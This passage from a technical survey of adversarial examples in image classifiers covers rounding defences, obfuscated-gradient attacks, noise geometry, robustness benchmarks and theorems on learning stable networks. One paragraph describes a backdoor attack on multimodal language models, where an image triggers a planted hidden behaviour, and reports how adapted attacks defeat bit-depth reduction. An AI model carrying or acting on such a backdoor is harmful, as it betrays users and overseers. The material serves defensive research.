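Researchers have also tried more elaborate kinds of discretisation. In 2018, Buckman and colleagues proposed *thermometer encoding*, which replaces each colour value with a row of bits, each set to 1 if the value exceeds that bit's threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. They wanted to break the nearly linear response of networks to their inputs, which some researchers blamed for adversarial examples. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) added randomness to the discretisation so that an attacker can't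 predict the exact result. The paper tested this defence on ImageNet with the strongest attacks the researchers could devise.

### Hidden gradients

Most strong attacks rely on the *gradient*, the rate at which the classifier's error measure rises with each input value. One standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a small distance in the direction that increases the error, and brings it back whenever it leaves the perturbation ball. Rounding is constant within each grid cell and jumps at the edges, so its slope is zero or undefined. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even if a misclassified image is nearby.

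Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many apparently strong defences worked by hiding the gradient in ways like this. To attack a network that rounds its input, they ran each image through the rounding step and the network as usual, but calculated the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged and so had a slope of 1. This gradient is inaccurate but good enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp when calculating the gradient. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

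A CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy against the designers' own attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with *adversarial training* (training on adversarial examples), they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

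Athalye and colleagues also attacked five image transformations that Guo and co-workers had proposed as defences for ImageNet classifiers, including bit-depth reduction. They circumvented bit-depth reduction by treating its slope as 1. The strongest defence, which was not bit-depth reduction alone, had kept over 60% accuracy, and the attack reduced this to 0%. In total, they examined nine defences without proofs from a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

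Adding randomness to the rounding helps somewhat. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested attacks of this kind against fixed bit-depth reduction and a version with random noise. The attacks succeeded against both, but the randomised version required ℓ2 changes at least 25% larger, or at least 75% larger with more noise.

One warning sign of a hidden gradient is that an attacker with less information does better. In the designers' tests, an attack with full access to the adversarially trained thermometer network left its accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different network reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs:

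- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some images keep their class even when the attacker can change them without limit.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can hide its gradient without showing any of these five signs. They therefore considered it a mistake to treat the absence of the signs as evidence that a defence is sound, as other researchers had begun to do.

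### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose coarse rounding as a defence. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a printing technique that rounds each pixel and passes the rounding error to its neighbours. The paper tests this on DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model whose classification accuracy falls from 94.89% to almost zero under attack. Rounding to three levels per value stops the attack and preserves accuracy on normal images, while two levels remove too much of the picture and twenty let the attack through. The earlier failures suggest that such results deserve weight only when the attacker has accounted for the rounding.

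*DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG compression, which rounds the strengths of wave patterns in an image instead of its pixel values, against attacks adapted to the defence. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, accuracy with JPEG dropped close to zero on all four networks. The paper reports 50–60% for its own method, which uses several learned filters.

*Keep It Real* (2025) found a partial exception among learned compression methods. Some of them failed against adapted attacks, but those designed to produce realistic-looking images lost only a little accuracy. These methods reconstruct the whole picture, so their results don't show that rounding each pixel would work.

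*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest recent test of bit-depth reduction. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a language model that accepts images, then adjusts an image to trigger it. This is easier than attacking an untampered model, but the paper compares the same attack when the attacker accounts for the rounding and when they don't.

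| Bits per value | Attack success, rounding ignored | Attack success, rounding allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

The adapted attack treats the slope of the rounding step as 1, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. Rounding to 4 bits, which had seemed a perfect defence, worked only against attackers who did not take the rounding into account.

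## How much more does chosen noise harm a classifier than random noise?

An attacker who chooses the direction of the noise can usually change a classifier's answer with much smaller noise than if the direction were random. If the decision boundary is flat, random noise in d dimensions must be about √d times longer than the shortest change that crosses it. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for image classifiers, √d is about 388.

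### The gap at a flat boundary

Suppose an input lies at ℓ2 distance r from a flat boundary, and Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate. We can split this noise into a part that points straight at the boundary (or straight away from it) and a part that runs parallel to it. Only the first part can change the class. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the first part is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. The noise crosses the boundary with probability

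Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t.

The whole noise vector has length close to σ√d, because its squared length is a sum of d squares that average σ² each. Only about 1/√d of that length points towards or away from the boundary. Noise with σ = r has length close to r√d and crosses the boundary 16% of the time, whereas a chosen perturbation needs only length r to reach it.

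The formula also gives the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below 1/2, the boundary is at distance r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If noise with σ = 0.1 gives the wrong class 1% of the time, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because a standard normal variable is below −2.33 with probability 1%. The noise vector has length about 39, which is about 167 times that distance. The ratio would be 388, the square root of 150,528, if σ were equal to r, but here σ is 2.33 times smaller than r.

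A perturbation of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.0006, or 15% of one step on the 8-bit grid. The random noise typically changes a value by about 25 steps.

Rounding an image of this size to 8 bits typically causes an error of ℓ2 length 0.44, nearly twice the distance to the boundary in this example. But if the rounding errors in different pixels are independent, the error's component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.0011, so rounding almost never changes the class. An ℓ2 guarantee that covers every rounding error is therefore much stricter than necessary when the errors are independent.

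*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does the same calculation for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the boundary is again 0.23 away, and the noise has length 5.54. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, since in three dimensions the noise would have length 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

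The √d advantage also depends on the noise being independent across coordinates. If an error shifts all values equally, as a camera's wrong black level does, and that shift points straight at the boundary, the error's full length counts and the advantage disappears. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to correlated Gaussian noise, sparse noise and quantisation noise.

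### How curvature changes the √d law

A curved boundary can remove the gap or make it much larger. Suppose the input's class occupies a ball of radius 10r, and the input is r from its surface. Random noise runs almost parallel to the nearest part of the surface, but the surface curves into its path. By Pythagoras, the noise leaves the ball at a length of about √19 × r, or 4.4r, instead of 388r. If the input is at the centre of the ball, the surface is equally far away in every direction, so there is no gap.

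Suppose instead that the *other* class occupies a ball of radius 10r, whose nearest point is r from the input. Noise can hit this ball only if its direction is within about 65° of the direction to the ball's centre. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all random directions are within 1° of perpendicular to any given direction. Random noise of any size would therefore almost never land in the ball, although an attacker could reach it with a change of size r.

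Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d law holds up to constant factors when the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is flat enough. They measure curvature by finding, at each boundary point, the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the smallest of these balls' radii, so a flat boundary has curvature zero.

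Their condition is very strict for purely random noise. It requires R to be at least 5d times r, which is about 175,000 in the example above, whereas the longest diagonal of the cube of all possible images is 388. This is because random noise must have a length of about √d × r to reach the boundary. Over that length, a boundary of radius R bends by about dr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A boundary that bends sharply in only a few directions can still follow the law, because random noise has only a small component in each of them.

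Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly chosen noise, where an attacker uses the best combination of m random directions. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the distance to the boundary. When m is 1% of d, that is only about 10 times the distance.

They tested this prediction on four networks, one for handwritten digits, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new set of random directions for each, and searched for the smallest perturbation within those directions that changed the class. The average was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction in every test. However, even the smallest sets had 1% as many directions as the input has dimensions, or about 1,500 for ImageNet, so these measurements don't directly test a single random direction. The boundaries also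 looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where several classes met, but a slice shows only a few of the directions in which a boundary could bend.

### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

Ford and colleagues tested whether errors in random noise predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would be 2.33σ from the image. They compared this prediction with the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either normally or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

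Most of the measured distances were close to those predicted by assuming a flat boundary. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, which predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.106. The attack found an error at 0.12. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

An error rate for one wrong class predicts the distance to that class only. In another example, the classifier labeled a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the label was "indri" (a kind of lemur).

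The paper also includes a result that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If Gaussian noise around an image causes errors at a rate μ below 1/2, then at least half of the *noisy* copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This is the same expression as before, and when the boundary is flat, exactly half of the noisy copies are within that distance.

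The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image. Suppose the region a classifier assigns to a class is a ball centred on a clean 224 × 224 image, and noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image outside the ball 1% of the time. The ball's radius must be about 39, which is also the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, because almost all the noise vectors have nearly the same length. Experiments show that trained networks that make errors in noise also have errors near clean images, but this depends on their boundaries being fairly flat.

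### Why good accuracy in noise is not enough

The distance in the flat case grows very slowly as the error rate falls. If a tester tries 1,000 noisy copies of an image and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With σ = 0.1, that puts a flat boundary as close as 0.27. A million copies without an error would raise this distance only to about 0.45. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, σ = 0.6, an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ or less is needed before the nearest error can be 5 units away. (Certificates based on added noise, which a later section covers, use closely related mathematics.)

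If the boundary curves away, as in the example with the other class inside a ball, the classifier may make no errors under random noise even though there is an error at distance r. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already shown that robustness to random noise is clearly distinct from robustness to chosen perturbations.

A network that resists small chosen perturbations isn't guaranteed to be accurate in random noise either. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that adversarial training had made robust to small ℓ∞ changes. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network in effect rounds its pixels to black or white, so the flat-boundary model doesn't describe it.

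Noise tests can still expose weak defences with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that attacks had already broken, including bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this test is a reason to suspect a defence, but passing it is little evidence that the defence will withstand an attacker.

### Natural corruptions

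Real images suffer from blur, fog and compression as well as random noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure accuracy under such conditions. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They don't depend on the classifier, so the benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance. Because ImageNet-C leaves out occlusions, translations and rotations, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) proposed a broader benchmark.

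Training against one kind of corruption can make a classifier worse at another. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) raised accuracy on images with shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%, but lowered accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 19.4%. Adversarial training had a similar but milder effect, with accuracies of 82.8% on shot noise and 55.3% on low contrast. Reducing contrast changes all the pixels in a coordinated way, so the calculation for independent noise doesn't apply.

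Small details of how images are stored can also affect accuracy. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise directly. It was only 10% accurate on the published files, which contain the same corruption after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error, which is a model's error rate on each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, so lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network, scores 76.7 in OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c*, an online list of results. Another such list, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, ranks DINOv2 first with a 2023 result of 28.2. Attacks defeated this same model almost completely in the dithering experiments described earlier.

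Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar images, because modern models learn from huge collections of web images that already include blur, noise and compression. This limitation matters less to someone whose camera produces those same defects, since the model benefits from being familiar with them.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It has only 16 broad classes. A large vision model that was 99.8% accurate on undistorted images scored between 24.6% (stickers) and 88.2% (a checkerboard of light and dark squares) on the distorted ones. After training on the same distortions, it scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to classify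 most of them.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Across the six distortions, the best models matched or beat the best participants, although people did better on the strongest version of one distortion. The general-purpose models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the results don't cover the leading systems of 2026.

### Accuracy under attack

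The leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Some of these attacks use the network's internal workings, and others use only its outputs. RobustBench has a separate ranking for natural corruptions. The table compares leading results from the leaderboard as of April 2026 for attacks on CIFAR and August 2025 for corruptions. The ImageNet result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), an analysis of RobustBench models.

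| Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural corruptions | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-10, attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, same attack, ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), attack at 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, attack at 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Natural corruptions, many of them plainly visible, lower the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while adversarial changes that are much harder to see lower the accuracy of the best model under attack by 20 points. Random noise of a similar size does far less damage. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise with σ = 0.075, which has a typical ℓ2 length of 4.2, and it was 90.4% accurate in that noise.

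The attack figures are upper limits on true robustness, since a stronger attack might find more errors. For example, MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have put it first on the RobustBench leaderboard, but an attack adapted to the method reduced this to 73.10%. The ImageNet model in the table also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be somewhat too high. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invited researchers to submit adapted attacks to find such overestimates.

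Progress on these rankings has slowed. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench is from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still took 17 of its robust ImageNet classifiers from that leaderboard.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The most robust model was 78.80% accurate, 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

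## Can training be relied on to find a stable boundary?

Training often finds an accurate boundary without finding a stable one, where "stable" means that small changes to an input rarely change its class. For example, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the comparison above was accurate on unaltered images but wrong on every attacked one. Perhaps no network is both accurate and stable on such a task, or one exists but no program can find it from examples, or a program could find it but the usual training methods pick a different network. There are theorems about each possibility, and people often cite one as if it proved another. All of them concern the search for a good classifier, which is a separate problem from the impossibility of classifying inputs exactly on the boundary.

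### A task that outgrows every fixed network

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) describes tasks for which accurate and stable networks exist, but not among networks whose size was fixed in advance. Each task divides a square (or a cube in more dimensions) into stripes based only on the first coordinate, x₁, and the stripes get narrower towards x₁ = 0. In one version, points with x₁ from 1/2 up to 1 are in class 0, those from 1/3 up to 1/2 are in class 1, those from 1/4 up to 1/3 are in class 0, and the classes keep alternating forever.

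The data consist of one point from each stripe, with first coordinates 2/3, 2/5, 2/7 and so on. The second coordinate, x₂, is 0 for class 0 and a small number δ for class 1. Points in the wide stripes are the most likely to appear in a sample, but the probabilities fall slowly enough that points from new, narrower stripes keep appearing in large samples.

A network can classify all these points correctly by computing ReLU(x₂/δ), which is 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1. But an attacker can then change the network's answer by lowering x₂ from δ to 0, even though the correct class stays the same.

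To resist this attack, the network has to follow the stripes, but its size limits how many it can follow. Along a straight line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of N ReLU units has at most N + 1 straight pieces, because each unit adds at most one corner. Each piece crosses the threshold between the classes at most once, so the answer changes at most N + 1 times. With several hidden layers, the limit is the product of N + 1 over all the layers, where N is the number of units in each layer. We call this limit M.

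The theorem says that there are uncountably many such labellings f, and a constant C, for which the following is true. Take any of these labellings, any norm and any ε > 0. There are then uncountably many probability distributions that cause trouble for every choice of layer sizes with at least one hidden layer. For any such distribution and layer sizes, any p between 0 and 1, and any whole number q, draw a training set and a test set with at least C × max(p⁻³, (qM)^1.5) points in total. With probability above 1 − p, all of these statements hold:

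- Some network of the chosen size classifies every training and test point correctly. It also minimises the training error, for any error measure that is zero only for a perfect fit.
- For every network of that size, a single change shorter than ε moves at least q of the points to inputs that the network gets wrong. The change alters at most two coordinates.
- Some other network agrees with f everywhere within a certain ℓ∞ radius of every training and test point.

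The second statement covers every network of the chosen size, so it holds for any training method. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't solve the problem while the architecture stays fixed. They add that if adversarial training increases stability, it must reduce performance. This doesn't follow, because the q vulnerable points that the theorem guarantees may all be rare. For example, a network with two hidden layers and about 2,000 units can follow the first 1,000 stripes and use x₂ only for the rest. It classifies every point in the sequence correctly, and changing x₂ doesn't affect its output on the first 1,000 points, which have about 97% of the probability. It is therefore more stable than the network that uses x₂ alone, and just as accurate.

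### How much depends on the fixed size?

In the theorem, the distribution is chosen before the layer sizes, so no single network size is enough for samples of every size. But the required sample size grows with M, and a designer who picks a larger network for a larger dataset may never reach the required sample size. The stable network in the proof has a single hidden layer, with two units for each stripe it follows, and anyone who knew the pattern of stripes could write down its weights. The theorem therefore shows that a search among networks of one size eventually fails, not that stable networks are impossible to compute.

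The proof also works only for very large samples, because it requires C to be about four million. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a dataset like CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images, whatever the network. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, with q = 1 and p = 1/2, the sample must have about four billion points. The radius in the third statement is then at most about 10⁻⁶⁵, far too small to matter for any measured input.

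A better proof might improve these constants, but narrow stripes would still be necessary for the argument. It takes about 100 stripes to exhaust 100 units, and the hundredth is only about 1/10,000 wide. If ε is larger than the width of a stripe, the correct class changes within ε of the point in that stripe, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust at ε there. The contrast between fragile and stable networks is therefore fair only when ε is smaller than the stripe's width.

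A second theorem in the paper concerns programs that can read the training inputs to any desired accuracy and must report the outputs of a best-fitting network of a given size on those inputs. For every program of this kind, including those that use random numbers, there are training sets for which such a network exists but the program's answer is off by a fixed amount with probability arbitrarily close to 1/2.

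The proof uses the same striped points. A small network fits them perfectly if δ is positive, but if δ is exactly zero, the points lie on a line, and a large enough set of them alternates too often for any network of that size to fit. A program that reads approximations can never confirm that δ is exactly zero, just as the sign test can never confirm that its input is zero.

### Recovering a network from its own outputs

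*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* shows that exact recovery is impossible even when the training data come from a network of the right size, which guarantees that a perfect fit exists (Theorem 3.7). For inputs from a bounded region, the theorem covers any architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer and any computable activation function that has a finite Lipschitz constant and is not a straight line.

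For any tolerance and any program that turns n samples into weights, the theorem gives a network on which the program fails. Whichever n inputs we use to sample this network, the program's weights differ by more than the tolerance from those of every network that computes the same function. By Corollary 3.9, no program can recover every network's function exactly, even if someone chooses helpful samples for each network.

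Three ReLU units can add a narrow triangular spike to an otherwise flat function. Even a very low spike can have steep sides, which a network of fixed size can produce only with large weights. The training program's weights depend continuously on the data, so they stay below some bound for all datasets with inputs from the region and outputs between −1 and 1. The program therefore can't reproduce a low spike that needs weights far above this bound, even if some of the samples lie on the spike.

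The published proof compares two networks that compute nearly the same function with very different weights. It assumes that both are sampled at the same inputs, although the theorem allows different inputs for each. The argument from bounded weights does not need this assumption, provided the program accepts arbitrary real data.

Failing to recover a function exactly does little harm to a classifier. If a threshold on a single output separates two classes, a spike of height 0.001 can change the class of an input only if its output is within 0.001 of the threshold. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an unstable boundary.

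Approximate recovery is possible on the training data. Theorem 4.5 of the same paper describes a program that tries every network of the given architecture with fractional weights in turn, until one matches every training output to within a chosen error. The search always succeeds because some fractional weights are close enough to the true ones. Any network the program returns fits the training data to within that error, but which one it returns may depend on which approximations of the data it reads, so the result is not a computable function of the data in the strict sense.

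The paper acknowledges that such a search is far too slow to use. It also notes that fitting the training data is a weak achievement, since a program could do so by storing the answers in a table. The proof sets the error and the number of samples in advance, but a program could take both as inputs.

Theorem 4.6 extends the guarantee to new inputs if the true weights are below a known bound and the activation function has a finite Lipschitz constant. The program can then calculate a radius around each training input within which its network stays close to the true one. If the training inputs form a fine enough grid, the regions within these radii cover the whole domain. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so even a grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁷² points.

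This positive result is compatible with the second theorem of Bastounis and colleagues. The program in Theorem 4.5 can keep searching until it finds a good fit because one is guaranteed to exist, and there is no such guarantee for the striped training sets.

### Accuracy limits in image reconstruction

In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) found a more gradual limit. They studied how to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has unknown values, as in some magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A standard approach is to solve an optimisation problem for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple description. They proved that, for such problems, networks exist that map measurements to solutions as accurately as required.

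For any whole number K above 2, there are classes of these problems for which no program, even one that uses random numbers, can compute such a network from training data correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. A program can reach K − 1 digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples, while K − 2 digits takes only a few. These limits hold even though the problems are *well-conditioned*, meaning that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the solution.

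The paper illustrates this with two kinds of network and three classes of problem. Errors stayed between 0.26 and 0.30 on the first class, between 0.0026 and 0.0030 on the second, and between 0.0000015 and 0.000003 on the third. In each case, both networks reached K − 1 digits but not K.

Under certain conditions, a program can build networks that recover images from measurements both accurately and stably. The main danger is that two very different images may produce nearly the same measurements. A method that recovers both must turn a tiny change in the measurements into a large change in the image. If this cannot happen for the kind of image expected, a program can build a stable network by turning the steps of an optimisation method into layers. Each additional layer reduces the error by a roughly constant factor, until the error reaches a limit set by the noise and by how well the image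 fits the expected kind.

A stable network can still give wrong results. One trained only on pictures of ellipses was quite stable, but it almost completely erased a detail that was not in its training pictures.

These results do not apply directly to classification, where an answer is either right or wrong. Small errors in the scores can change the class only when the margin is also small, so a limit on the number of correct digits matters only near the boundary.

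### Learnable, but not in a reasonable time

Training may also take too long to find a stable classifier, even when one exists and can be computed. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task where this happens for a large family of learning methods.

As in the striped task, a single fragile coordinate reveals the class. It is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, and standard methods find that classifier quickly. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase this information. The other d coordinates also encode the class, in a form that is much harder to erase. They look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where the two classes concentrate in separate, interleaved regions.

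Bubeck and colleagues hid these places by matching the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to some high power, in both classes to those of Gaussian noise. A learner therefore can't use these averages to tell either class from noise. The small gaps between the classes add up across the hidden directions, so a classifier that knew these directions could withstand changes much larger than ρ.

The obstacle is computation rather than the number of examples. About d examples are enough to identify a robust classifier, because a learner could test every possible set of hidden directions against them, but the number of possible sets is exponential in a power of d. Bubeck and colleagues prove that any *statistical query* algorithm needs a similarly huge number of steps. Such an algorithm doesn't use individual examples, only averages of functions over the data, each with a small error. Many standard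 methods work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

Some methods fall outside this family, such as classifying an input by its nearest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believe that their task is hard for all algorithms but have not proved it. They say the most important open question is whether natural data are hard in the same way.

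In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) studied whether a program can learn robustly at all, rather than how quickly. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning means finding, with high probability, a classifier that is nearly as good as the best in a given family. They showed that some families can be learned by a program in the ordinary sense and are robustly learnable in principle, but no program can learn them robustly. Proving these two properties separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a program can find a robust classifier.

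### Are real images like these examples?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in common image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 8/255.

So some classifier is both accurate and robust on the training images. One such classifier gives every input the class of its nearest training image. A training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.21 from every other. Moving the input by t changes each of these distances by at most t, so no other class can become the nearest until t reaches 0.105. This classifier is therefore correct on every training image and robust to changes of up to 8/255, about 0.031. Images this far apart are unlike the narrow stripes of Bastounis and colleagues, so their theorem doesn't explain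 why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail.

However, this rule may be wrong about new images, and we can infer little from separation alone about whether a better one can be learned. If we fill two images of this size with random values between 0 and 1, at least one value will almost certainly differ between them by more than 0.9, so random images are even further apart than the CIFAR-10 classes. If we then assign their classes by tossing a coin, the nearest-image rule is again perfect and robust on the training set, but no rule can predict the classes of new images better than chance.

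Human vision is better evidence that a stable rule exists for natural images. Bubeck and colleagues note that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. This doesn't show that a network could learn such a rule from 50,000 small pictures.

Results from adversarial training show that the training method matters a great deal. The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard keeps most of its accuracy under the attacks that defeat the ordinary network completely. Its architecture was also fixed before training, so a fixed architecture can't fully explain why the ordinary network fails. The remaining errors could come from too little data, too little computation or a poor method, and we can't tell which from the theorems above.

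The constructions suggest why ordinary training fails to find a stable boundary. In both the striped task and the hidden-directions task, a fragile coordinate predicts the class perfectly, so training that rewards only accuracy does not favour a more stable feature. Bastounis and colleagues believe that real networks learn unstable features in the same way. Adversarial training penalises reliance on such features, as does training a network to make its stability easier to prove.

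## How does the activation function shape the boundary?

The activation function limits the shapes of boundary that a network's weights can produce. ReLU gives boundaries made of flat pieces, and smooth activations give curved ones. If the activation jumps between fixed values, the boundary can lie only where some unit jumps. A network with two inputs and two hidden units can show all three cases.

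### One small network

The hidden units compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The score for class 1 is φ(h₁) + φ(h₂) − b, where φ is the activation function and b is a constant. The score for class 0 is always zero, so the network returns class 1 when the class 1 score is positive and class 0 otherwise. The margin is therefore the absolute value of the class 1 score.

A ReLU unit is on when its pre-activation h is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The lines h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0 run diagonally through the origin and cut the plane into quarters, each with its own formula for the output.

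| Quarter | Units on | Score of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | both | 2x₁ − b |
| Top | h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ − b |
| Bottom | h₂ only | x₁ − x₂ − b |
| Left | neither | −b |

When b = 1, the boundary in the right quarter is the line x₁ = 0.5, for x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Two diagonals run left from the ends of this segment, along x₁ + x₂ = 1 at the top and x₁ − x₂ = 1 at the bottom. If b rises to 1.1, the segment moves right by 0.05 and each diagonal moves outward by about 0.07, so a small change in the weights moves the boundary only slightly.

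If ReLU is replaced with a step function, which returns 1 when its argument is above zero and 0 otherwise, the score is 2 − b in the right quarter, 1 − b at the top and bottom, and −b on the left. When 1 ≤ b < 2, class 1 is exactly the right quarter, the cone where x₁ > |x₂|. The boundary lies on the units' thresholds and doesn't move as b changes within this range. But when b drops just below 1, class 1 jumps to three quarters of the plane, and when b reaches 2, class 1 disappears.

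With b = 1.5, the score jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 at the edge of the cone, so the two classes never tie. For activations that jump like this, "boundary" has to mean the place where the classifier's answer changes.

A staircase activation lies between these two. Suppose φ returns 0 for arguments up to 0, 0.5 for those up to 0.5, 1 for those up to 1, and 1.5 for anything larger. With b = 1, the two diagonals are in the same places as with ReLU, but a zigzag replaces the vertical segment. It runs from (0.5, 0.5) through (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, −0.25) to (0.5, −0.5). As b increases from 1, the boundary doesn't move until b reaches 1.5, when it jumps to a new position.

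Finer steps make the zigzag shallower and the jumps smaller, so the boundary gets closer to ReLU's. But every tooth still has sides at 45°, however many levels there are, so the line perpendicular to the boundary never points along x₁ as it does with ReLU.

### Flat pieces and how many there are

In the ReLU network, the input (2, 0) has score 3. The score falls by 2 for each unit of movement to the left, so the linear formula gives a distance of 3/2 = 1.5, which is correct. The formula works only if the nearest boundary point is in the same quarter as the input. At (−1, 0) both units are off and the slope of the score is zero, so the formula gives an infinite distance, although the boundary is 1.41 away.

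Larger ReLU networks have the same structure. They divide the input space into *activation regions*, and within each region the same units are on. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) derives the linear function for a region by multiplying the weight matrices together, with zeros in place of the units that are off. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. Finding the nearest boundary point within one region is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, but searching every region is difficult because a network with N units could have up to 2ᴺ of them.

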